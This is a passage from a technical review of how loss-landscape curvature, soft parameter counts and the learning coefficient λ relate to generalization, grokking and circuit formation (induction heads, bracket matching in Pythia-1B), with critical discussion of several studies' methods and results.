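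This is the same sum as in the PAC-Bayes penalty. Directions with curvature far below $z$ now contribute almost nothing each. For the spectrum above, the sum depends heavily on $z$:

| $h_1/z$ | Half the sum of logarithms | Share from the top 3 million directions |
|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 53,000 | 63% |
| $10^6$ | 3.0 million | 37% |
| $10^8$ | 84 million | 8% |

The calculation is practical at the coarser resolutions because, as with the soft count, the flattest directions matter only through their total curvature. But the answer then depends on the width of the prior, the number of examples, and how far the trained weights lie from the prior's center.

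Even with a prior, a lower soft count does not guarantee a larger region. Suppose network A has curvatures of 10,000 and 0.0001 in its two directions, while network B has 0.1 in both. At $z=0.01$, the soft count is 1.01 for A and 1.82 for B. But half the sum of logarithms is 6.9 for A and 2.4 for B, so B's region is about 90 times larger, ignoring the distance penalty.

The exact relation between the two quantities is

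$$\frac12\sum_k\ln\Big(1+\frac{h_k}{z}\Big)=\frac12\int_z^\infty N(z')\,\frac{dz'}{z'} .$$

The log-volume adds up the soft counts at every resolution coarser than $z$. If one network has a lower count at all of those resolutions, its region is larger. A lower count at only one resolution doesn't guarantee a larger region. In the example, A's steep direction still counts as a full parameter at resolutions where both of B's directions count for almost nothing.

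### Measuring the region directly

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated volumes without computing a spectrum. They moved from the trained weights in a random direction until the predictions differed from the original ones by 0.01 nats on average. They repeated this in many directions and combined the distances into a volume for the enclosed region, weighted by the distribution of initial weights. The result estimates the probability that a randomly initialized network would land in that region.

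For a Pythia language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability was one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits often used to store one. Either the true region is much larger than estimated, or the trained weights lie far from typical initial values.

Sampling random lines is likely to underestimate the volume because each line mixes steep and flat directions. For example, a network might have 1,000 directions, half with curvature 1 and half with 0.01. The curvature along a random line is then close to the ordinary average, 0.505, but the volume depends on the geometric mean, 0.1. A typical sample therefore gives a volume too small by a factor of about 10^350. For the power-law example with 150 million parameters and no prior, the factor is about 10^(64 million).

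Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling flat directions more often, using the gradient sizes that Adam tracks. This raised their estimates considerably, though they say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true volume. In a network with 4,810 parameters, they also used the full curvature matrix to choose directions, which would give the exact volume if the region were an ellipsoid. This barely improved on random directions, while Adam's cruder values did much better. The curvature at the trained weights may therefore be a poor guide to the shape of the region.

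When they varied the allowed change in predictions, the estimated volume grew as the $p/2$ power of that change, as if every direction were curved. They suggest that the prior or their use of prediction changes instead of the loss may explain this. A simpler explanation is that the method gives a power of $p/2$ for any quadratic, whatever its spectrum, as long as the prior doesn't limit the distance along each line. That distance grows as the square root of the allowed change, even if most eigenvectors are flat.

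Their best evidence for the volume argument comes from an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one version normally and "poisoned" another by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one generalized worse and ended in a smaller region, as the argument predicts. Its region was smaller even when they measured predictions only on the ordinary training images. Both ways of sampling directions gave the same order, so the result is less likely to be an artifact. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until about step 30,000. Volume is therefore a poor guide to generalization when networks have not yet fitted their data equally well.

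### Does training end in large regions?

The most direct test is to remove gradient descent. Wilson describes a 2022 experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until they found networks with low training loss. These networks generalized about as well as trained ones, so gradient descent can't be the reason they generalized. But random search works only on very simple tasks, because the number of tries needed is roughly one divided by the probability of success.

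Mingard and colleagues compared gradient descent with Bayesian inference in their small network. They multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training examples. The result predicted the main features of the distribution of functions found in 1,000 training runs. This is good evidence that volume can explain why a network with so many parameters generalizes at all. They treat why one reasonably good network does better than another as a separate question, and expect the optimizer and the learning of features to matter more there. People usually want to use an effective dimension to answer this second question.

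Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent shrinks the distance to the minimum along the $k$-th eigenvector by a factor of $e^{-h_kt}$ after time $t$. At $t=10$, the distance along a direction with curvature 1 is 0.005% of its starting value, while the distance along a direction with curvature 0.01 is still 90%. The weights therefore end up far more concentrated along steep directions than they would be under the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose find it more plausible that training ends up in each of several separate regions with probability proportional to the region's volume, which is a weaker claim.

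Even that claim can fail, because the region from which training reaches a solution is different from the region of good solutions. For example, a loss with one parameter between 0 and 10 could have a ridge at 8. The left valley is 8 units wide but has low loss over only 0.1 units, while the right valley is 2 units wide and has low loss over 1 unit. Gradient descent from a random start ends in the left valley 80% of the time, but a Bayesian posterior that is uniform over the low-loss parts has only 9% of its probability there.

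Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested the link by intervention. They trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses, using data that a network could also fit by checking that there were equal numbers of opening and closing ones. They then added training sequences chosen to change the learning coefficient λ of one solution relative to the other, and trained 100 networks on each data set. To see which rule a network had learned, they tested it on sequences with equal numbers but wrong nesting:

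| Training data | Effect on estimated λ | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31% |
| With "almost nested" sequences | rises for the nesting rule, barely changes for the counting rule | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" sequences | falls for both, more for the nesting rule | 49.7% |

High accuracy means more networks learned the nesting rule. Both shifts were toward the solution whose λ had become relatively lower. The effect on λ was not entirely what Wang and Murfet had predicted, since they expected the "almost equal" sequences to raise λ for the counting rule. New examples also change the gradients throughout training, which could make one rule easier to learn for reasons unrelated to volume.

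### Grokking as a test case

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly generalizes. The memorizing and generalizing solutions have nearly the same training loss, so by the volume argument the generalizing one should have the larger region.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* makes this argument with λ. It studies addition modulo a prime $q$ in a network with $K$ hidden units whose activation function is the square. It derives these values:

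$$\lambda_{\text{memorizing}}\le\tfrac12\,qK,\qquad \lambda_{\text{generalizing}}=\tfrac12\,K(3q-1).$$

The paper describes grokking as a move from a higher λ to a lower one, but these formulas give the opposite order. With $q=53$ and $K=1{,}024$, as in its main experiment, λ is at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing one. The two values are not directly comparable because the formula for the memorizing solution treats the first layer as frozen, which leaves out most of the parameters.

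The argument still fails under a fairer comparison. The network has 162,816 parameters, and each hidden unit has one rescaling that leaves the output unchanged. Subtracting one parameter for each rescaling leaves 161,792. Half of that, 80,896, is the largest λ possible for any solution that uses every hidden unit. The formula gives the generalizing solution this maximum, so the generalizing solution can have a lower λ than the memorizing one only if it is an exceptional case. For example, λ would be 23,700 if only 300 of the hidden units were effectively distinct. The paper allows for such cases, but its derivation doesn't show that training finds them.

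The experiments are more favorable. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new data improved, even though the estimates used only training data. The trace of the Hessian followed almost the same path until grokking ended, so λ added little to this simpler measure of curvature during the transition. Afterward the trace rose while λ kept falling.

The final λ also grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width learned the same addition rule. So λ depends on how a network implements a function, and a higher λ doesn't necessarily mean a more complex function.

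Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, asked whether free energy, which combines the training loss with λ, predicts how long grokking takes. The idea comes from chemistry, where the waiting time for a reaction grows exponentially with the energy barrier. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among the networks that grokked, the logarithm of the waiting time fell as the measured free-energy difference grew, but the fit was weak. Lakkapragada counts this decrease as support for the idea, although the paper's formula implies an increase if the effective temperature is positive.

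A more basic problem is that the waiting time should depend on the height of the barrier between the two solutions, but the experiment measured their difference in free energy. The analysis also left out the 332 networks that never grokked, which may have had the longest waits. A second experiment, with 60 very small networks that learn in several steps, was inconclusive because the slope changed sign when Lakkapragada changed the method for detecting the steps.

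A footnote in the same paper describes a counterexample in which, on a sine-fitting task, a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower λ than a linear model that generalized. The two models have different architectures, so the argument could still hold for solutions within one network, but λ can't serve as a general test for memorization.

### Simplicity from the order of learning

Training might also find simple functions because it learns them first. Levine describes the clearest case, a deep linear network that Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved exactly. Suppose the task contains several independent patterns. In a two-layer network that starts with small, balanced weights, the learned strength $c$ of a pattern whose true strength is $b$ follows

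$$\frac{dc}{dt}=2c\,(b-c),$$

in suitable units of time. Growth is slow at first, because it is proportional to $c$ itself, then fast, and then levels off at $b$. Starting from $c=0.001$, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.5 and a pattern of strength 0.1 at time 23. If we stop at time 10, the network has learned the strong pattern almost completely and only 7% of the weak one. The result is a simple function, and nothing in the explanation refers to volume. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved that two-layer nonlinear networks also learn in stages when the target depends on only a few inputs.

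The order of learning can also explain the delay in grokking. In the account that the basin-selection paper builds on, the output layer first fits the training data using nearly random features, while the first layer barely changes. The gradients only later carry a clear enough signal for the first layer to learn features that generalize. This explains why memorization comes first, which a comparison of volumes cannot do, but it does not show whether the larger region helps keep the network at the generalizing solution.

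The two explanations may also be connected. In the deep linear network, each drop in the loss adds a pattern, so the function becomes more complex in steps. Levine poses the open problem of whether a version of λ rises at each step. Between drops, the network is near a saddle, where some directions lead downhill. The usual λ doesn't work there because the volume of parameters with a loss no higher than the saddle's doesn't shrink to zero.

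## Does effective dimension reveal when circuits form?

When a circuit forms, weights that hardly affected the loss may start to matter, so the effective dimension could change at that point in training. Researchers would like to use such changes to monitor networks without knowing in advance what to look for. A change in effective dimension could show that something in the network has changed, that a particular part has changed, or that a particular circuit has formed. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. Most studies use the learning coefficient λ, which they estimate by sampling nearby weights. For a quadratic loss, this estimate gives half the soft count.

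### Induction heads

Many of the experiments follow one circuit, which completes repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Marta Oliveira" and later repeats "Marta", a language model with this circuit raises the probability that "Oliveira" comes next, even if it never saw the name in training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) describe this as a match-and-copy operation in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*

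The circuit needs attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in two layers. A previous-token head in the first layer stores at each position which token came just before, so the position of "Oliveira" also holds "Marta". At the second "Marta", an induction head in the next layer attends to the position whose stored token matches the current one, finds "Oliveira" there, and copies it into the prediction.

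*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that language models form induction heads during an abrupt phase early in training. During the same phase, the models become much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. Disabling the heads in small models removes much of this ability. Induction heads are a good test for λ because we know how they work and roughly when they form.

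### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a language model with two layers of attention heads, no MLP blocks and about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ for the whole network throughout training, smoothed the curve, and drew a boundary wherever λ briefly stopped rising or falling. Then they looked for changes in the model within each stage:

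| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads started to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 17,000 to the end | The researchers found no significant change |

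This is encouraging because the estimate of λ uses no information about induction heads. Training runs with different random seeds also went through similar stages.

But the match is looser than the table suggests. The heads that later formed the circuit began to exchange information before step 6,500, and the previous-token heads kept developing after step 8,500. The researchers also drew the boundaries before they searched for changes. A search within any stretch of several thousand steps early in training would probably find a change, because the model is always learning something. Repeating the search with randomly placed boundaries would show how much of the match is due to λ.

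λ also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the previous-token heads were starting to form. So a new circuit does not always come with a rising λ, and we can't tell from the direction of a change whether the model is building something.

A second model showed more clearly that λ can change without a new circuit. It had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. It ignored the examples at first, then learned to use them between steps 1,000 and 40,000. From step 40,000 to 320,000, λ fell and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Meanwhile, many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero. When such a weight is zero, the weights that act only through it no longer affect the output. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the fall in λ.

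The trade-off between loss and λ in the free energy formula is a reason to expect sudden rises in λ as the data grow. In 2025, Liam Carroll and colleagues used this trade-off to explain why some regression transformers first learn a general method and later replace it with one specialized to their training tasks. Because the general method is transient, a measurement at the end of training would miss it. The usual trade-off argument does not explain falls in λ, however. Hoogland and colleagues note that lowering λ at the same loss would also lower the free energy, but they do not give a full explanation.

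### One attention head at a time

A change in λ for the whole network doesn't show where in the network the change happened. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated λ separately for each of the 16 attention heads in the same small language model, freezing all the weights outside that head.

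They sorted the heads by what each one did into two previous-token heads, two induction heads, one that attends to the current token, and eleven that mostly memorize common sequences of tokens. They then gave a clustering algorithm only the curves of λ over training, and it recovered the same groups. In the second layer, heads that memorized more sequences tended to end with a larger λ, while the induction heads and a head that matches brackets ended with smaller values. This makes sense if λ measures how much information it takes to specify a head's weights, since a rule is shorter than a long list of phrases.

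The researchers say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone, without the shape of the curves. The agreement is also less impressive with only 16 heads than it would be in a model with hundreds.

The two induction heads had nearly the same final λ on ordinary text, but one had a clearly larger λ on computer code. Disabling the heads one at a time showed that this head mattered more for repeated patterns of punctuation and special characters. Its λ on code also peaked several thousand steps later than the other head's. To check this timing, the researchers tracked the model's in-context learning with one induction head disabled at a time. The remaining improvement came at about the time the intact head's λ peaked. This is good evidence that λ can show which head is changing and roughly when, at least in a small model.

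λ also led them to a circuit they had not known about. They measured it on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only fairly simple sequences. For several first-layer heads, λ on this text fell in the later part of training, which suggested that those heads had given up some of the simple sequences. Further tests showed that they had started passing information to second-layer heads, including the one that closes brackets. Disrupting that connection raised the model's loss on nested brackets. So λ suggested where to look, and the interventions established what the heads were doing.

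Wang and colleagues also tried three measures based on the Hessian and the closely related Fisher matrix. The Hessian's trace showed the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at 6,500. It partly separated the types of head, though one of the induction heads looked much like the memorizing ones. The Fisher matrix's trace followed a similar course but was noisier. The third measure was the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold, but they found no gap in the spectrum where they could place it. They tried a fixed threshold of 500 (the largest eigenvalue reached about 5,000 during training) and a threshold of 7% of the current largest eigenvalue. The two counts disagreed, and neither showed the stages.

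The paper is right to call the counting experiment inconclusive. In a power-law spectrum with $s=1$, a threshold at a tenth of the largest eigenvalue counts only the ten steepest directions. The experiment shows that a count of the steepest directions doesn't mark the stages, but a count that includes the tail might do better.

λ gave a clearer picture than the Hessian's trace, but it also needed more careful tuning. When Wang and colleagues repeated the whole-network estimate on other kinds of text, the period of falling λ moved from steps 6,500–8,500 to about 5,500–8,000 for some of them. They think the main cause was not the text but a change in the inverse temperature $\tau$ from 23 to 30. A larger $\tau$ means a finer resolution, so the date of a stage can depend on the resolution, just as a count does.

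Restricting λ to one head may help because a circuit can involve very few directions. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that the training of a modified transformer on a minimal task stays within 19 dimensions of parameter space, and found that three of those account for the emergence of an induction head. If the data newly constrained three directions with ordinary curvature, λ would rise by at most 1.5, which would be easy to miss in an estimate for a whole network. This comparison is only suggestive, because the dimensions along which weights move during training need not be the directions that the data constrain at the end.

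### Flat directions can still be in use

A direction that looks flat on average can matter a lot for a few examples. Suppose only one text in 10,000 depends on a direction, and the curvature for that text is 10. The average curvature is then 0.001, and at $z=0.01$ the direction adds only 0.09 to the soft count.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) uses this idea to separate memorized text from more general abilities. It uses the K-FAC approximation to sort components of the weight matrices by curvature, then removes the flattest ones. The edited language models recite much less memorized text and keep much of their ability to reason, but get worse at arithmetic and recalling facts.

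In one sample, the prompt was a list that counted up in tens to 147. The original model continued to 197 and then wrote 008, 018, 028 and so on. The edited model wrote the same numbers through 008, then switched to 019, 029, 039, 049, 059 and 071. It still followed the general pattern, but with different digits.

The edit tests what a trained network uses its flat directions for, not when they formed. But it is relevant to finding circuits, because a mechanism used only on rare inputs could form without much effect on a dimension count averaged over ordinary text. This is consistent with the larger λ of the memorizing heads in the small model, since those heads had learned phrases that recur in many texts and so their directions were not flat on average.

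### A test on a circuit found by interventions

Ji and colleagues ran a harder test on Pythia-1B, which has 154 public checkpoints. They gave it strings of nested brackets of up to four types and scored the positions where the next token was a closing bracket. The final model ranked the correct bracket first at 59.5% of these positions. Most of its mistakes were opening brackets, which would usually have been valid too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

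They identified the circuit without using curvature. The model has 128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks, for a total of 144 components. They set each component's output to zero to see how much the model relied on it. They also disabled many components at once and restored them one by one until the model recovered 80% of its preference for the correct bracket. Further tests assigned roles to 26 components, which together encode the current token, track the open brackets, look up which type must close next, and write the answer.

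To check this account, the researchers removed the 24 directions that encode the open brackets from the components that write them. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the circuit is real, so the researchers could fairly ask whether it also shows up in the curvature.

At every checkpoint, they measured each component's causal effect, which is how far the predictions move when its output is set to zero. They also computed the Fisher matrix for the component's weights on the same strings. They expressed each weight change as a fraction of the typical weight in the same weight matrix, and estimated the Fisher matrix's spectrum with 32 Lanczos steps from each of four random vectors.

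The next table shows how closely changes in three measures followed changes in causal effect from one checkpoint to the next. Each figure is a median rank correlation, adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The figures for the last two measures are also adjusted for the Fisher trace. The last column uses the median causal effect across the model in place of each component's own effect.

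| Measure | All components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | With the model-wide effect instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Soft count at $z=10^{-6}$ | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Curvature along the output's size | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace shows that something is changing but is poor at showing where. For 97% of components, the trace tended to change along with the component's causal effect. But a component's trace followed the median effect across the model almost as closely as it followed the component's own effect, and its correlation with the effect of another component chosen at random was 0.26. The traces of different components also had very similar histories, falling by a median factor of 9.4 during training and rising again near the end.

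Changes elsewhere in the network can also change a component's trace. Ji and colleagues built hybrid networks that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. They found that the late rise in the trace came from earlier layers, which had changed the component's input. The component's own new weights would usually have lowered its trace. So a jump in one component's curvature does not show that training has rebuilt that component.

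The measure in the last row concerns a single direction, the overall size of a component's output. It clearly belongs to the component, but its success is not very surprising, because shrinking an output slightly is a mild version of setting it to zero. The two measurements should agree unless the network behaves very differently for large changes. The measure is useful for estimating a causal effect, but it does not count parameters.

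### Why a circuit can grow without raising the count

A component's soft count does reflect something specific to that component, since it tracks the component's causal effect much better than the model-wide soft count does. But this holds for components outside the circuit and hardly at all for those in it. Ji and colleagues say this is because a direction can add at most 1 to the soft count, however much it matters.

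Their simplest example is an output with mean $sw$, where $w$ is a weight with a trained value of 1 and $s$ sets how strongly it affects the output. If the output has unit variance, changing the weight changes the predictions by

$$K(w)=\tfrac12 s^2(w-1)^2.$$

Doubling $s$ quadruples both the curvature and the causal effect of setting the weight to zero, which is $\tfrac12s^2$. But λ is ½ for any positive $s$, because the data always constrain one direction.

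The same thing happens at a finite resolution. Suppose component A has ten fairly steep directions, component B has 1,000 nearly flat ones, and all the curvatures become four times as large. At $z=10^{-6}$:

| | Curvature of each direction | Fisher trace | Soft count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 9.999 → 9.9998 |
| Component B | 0.000001 → 0.000004 | 0.001 → 0.004 | 500 → 800 |

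Component A's trace rises far more than component B's, but only B's soft count changes noticeably. If training builds a circuit by strengthening directions that already matter, a count will not reflect most of that growth. It changes mainly when new directions become strong enough to be counted.

This explanation is plausible, but the correlation of 0.09 is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The correlation already adjusts for the Fisher trace, so it means only that, in circuit components, the count adds almost no information about causal effect beyond what the trace provides. The count could still change along with causal effect.

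The components in the circuit also changed during training. On strings with two types of bracket, recovering 80% of the model's preference took 24 components at step 1,000 but only 13 at the end. One head in the eighth layer helped at step 1,000, but by step 32,000 removing it improved the score. By then, another head in the same layer had become useful. A fixed list of 26 components therefore includes some that were gaining a role and others that were losing one.

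The result also depends on the resolution, as is usual when a spectrum has no gap. At $z=10^{-3}$, the correlation was 0.08 for circuit components and 0.12 for the others, so the contrast nearly disappears. The count grows as about the 0.6 power of $1/z$, which for an exact power law with $s$ above 1 would mean a decay exponent of about 1.7. This is steeper than the 0.96 that Meterez and colleagues fitted to the tail of their language model's spectrum, but they measured a whole network on ordinary text and in different units.

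The counts at the finest resolution may also be inaccurate, because 32 Lanczos steps may be too few. At $z=0.01$, the soft count of the median component was 13% below the value it would have if every curvature were far smaller than $z$, so the largest curvature must be at least about 0.0015. By the $h_1/m^2$ rule, 32 steps then resolve curvatures down to about 0.0000015 at best, but the main results use a slightly finer resolution. A run that is too short merges small curvatures into groups, which makes the soft count too high.

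Ji and colleagues checked their spectra with an independent sampling method, and the two agreed closely, but only down to $z=10^{-4}$. At $10^{-6}$, counts from four random starting vectors were within about 1.4% of one another, but this doesn't rule out an error from stopping too early, because all four runs would share it. Such an error might not affect how the count changes over time, so the correlations could still be right. It is harder to trust the count's faster growth at even finer resolutions, where it rose by factors of 6.7 and 8.4 per tenfold step instead of about four.

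### Does λ add anything to curvature here?

Ji and colleagues found that estimates of λ in Pythia-1B were almost entirely quadratic inside a region where the model's predictions barely changed, defined as a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.02 nats and a change in accuracy of at most 2 percentage points. Quartic (fourth-power) terms contributed only 0.032% of the estimate at $z=10^{-4}$.

The quartic share is small partly because the steps were small. The prior here moved each weight by only about 1% of its typical size, and the quartic share grows with the square of that distance. In a related measurement with moves of 40%, the share was 9.5%, but many samples had left the region at that distance. The small quartic share is good evidence that λ and curvature agree very close to this network, but it doesn't show whether they agree at the larger distances that other studies sample.

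The standard sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, strays much farther. With widely used settings, none of 48 sampling runs ended inside the region, and the estimate of λ was negative in at least 21 of 24 test conditions. With other settings, sampling the whole model raised its loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 nats expected from guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens. The sampler had moved so far that its output could not describe the shape of the loss near the trained weights.

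Although these samples were far from the network, the sampler's estimates rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket. The median correlation was 0.46 after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step, higher than for any measure taken close to the network. But from one checkpoint to the next, the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates followed the slow trend but didn't help date the change.

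This raises a doubt about the earlier results in small transformers, which used the same kind of sampler. Those models had a few hundred times fewer parameters, and Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates when the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough, so the sampler may have worked much better there. Measuring how far it moved the weights, and how much the predictions changed, would settle this. If it moved the weights too far, the curves could still be a useful signal of development, but they would not be estimates of λ.

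### From important parts to a circuit

At the final checkpoint, components with a larger estimated λ also tended to have a larger causal effect on bracket matching in artificial strings, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. Estimated λ may therefore fail to identify the important components on natural text, even if it does so on artificial strings. The natural-text correlation is less certain because that sample had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial one.

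These correlations also depended heavily on the units of the weights. They come from moving each weight in proportion to the typical weight in its matrix. When Ji and colleagues moved every weight by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. This is the reparameterization problem again. The choice of units affects which components look important, and researchers who didn't already know the causal effects would have no obvious way to choose the units.

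Even a perfect ranking of components would not identify a circuit, because components can compensate for each other's removal. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with an output of $a+b-ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. If $u$ and $v$ are small changes to $a$ and $b$, the squared error is $u^2v^2$, the same loss as in the earlier examples of λ. λ is ½ when both $a$ and $b$ can vary but 0 when only one can, so measuring them separately would suggest that neither matters.

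The eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B behaved much like this partway through training. At step 32,000, disabling all eight lowered the model's score for the correct bracket, relative to a wrong one, by 2.80. The effects of disabling them one at a time added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the two figures were much closer, at 1.56 and 1.33. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in their separate effects on the predictions, but at only 0.03 with changes in their joint effect on the score.

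Measuring components in pairs could help recover these connections. Ji and colleagues calculated how much changing one component's output alters the model's response to another, beyond what the Fisher matrix captures. Over training, this quantity had a median correlation of 0.14 to 0.16 with the extra effect of disabling both components in 43 circuit pairs, compared with about 0.05 in 43 control pairs. The difference appeared in three separate sets of strings, so it is probably real, but the relationship is too weak to identify the members of an unknown circuit.
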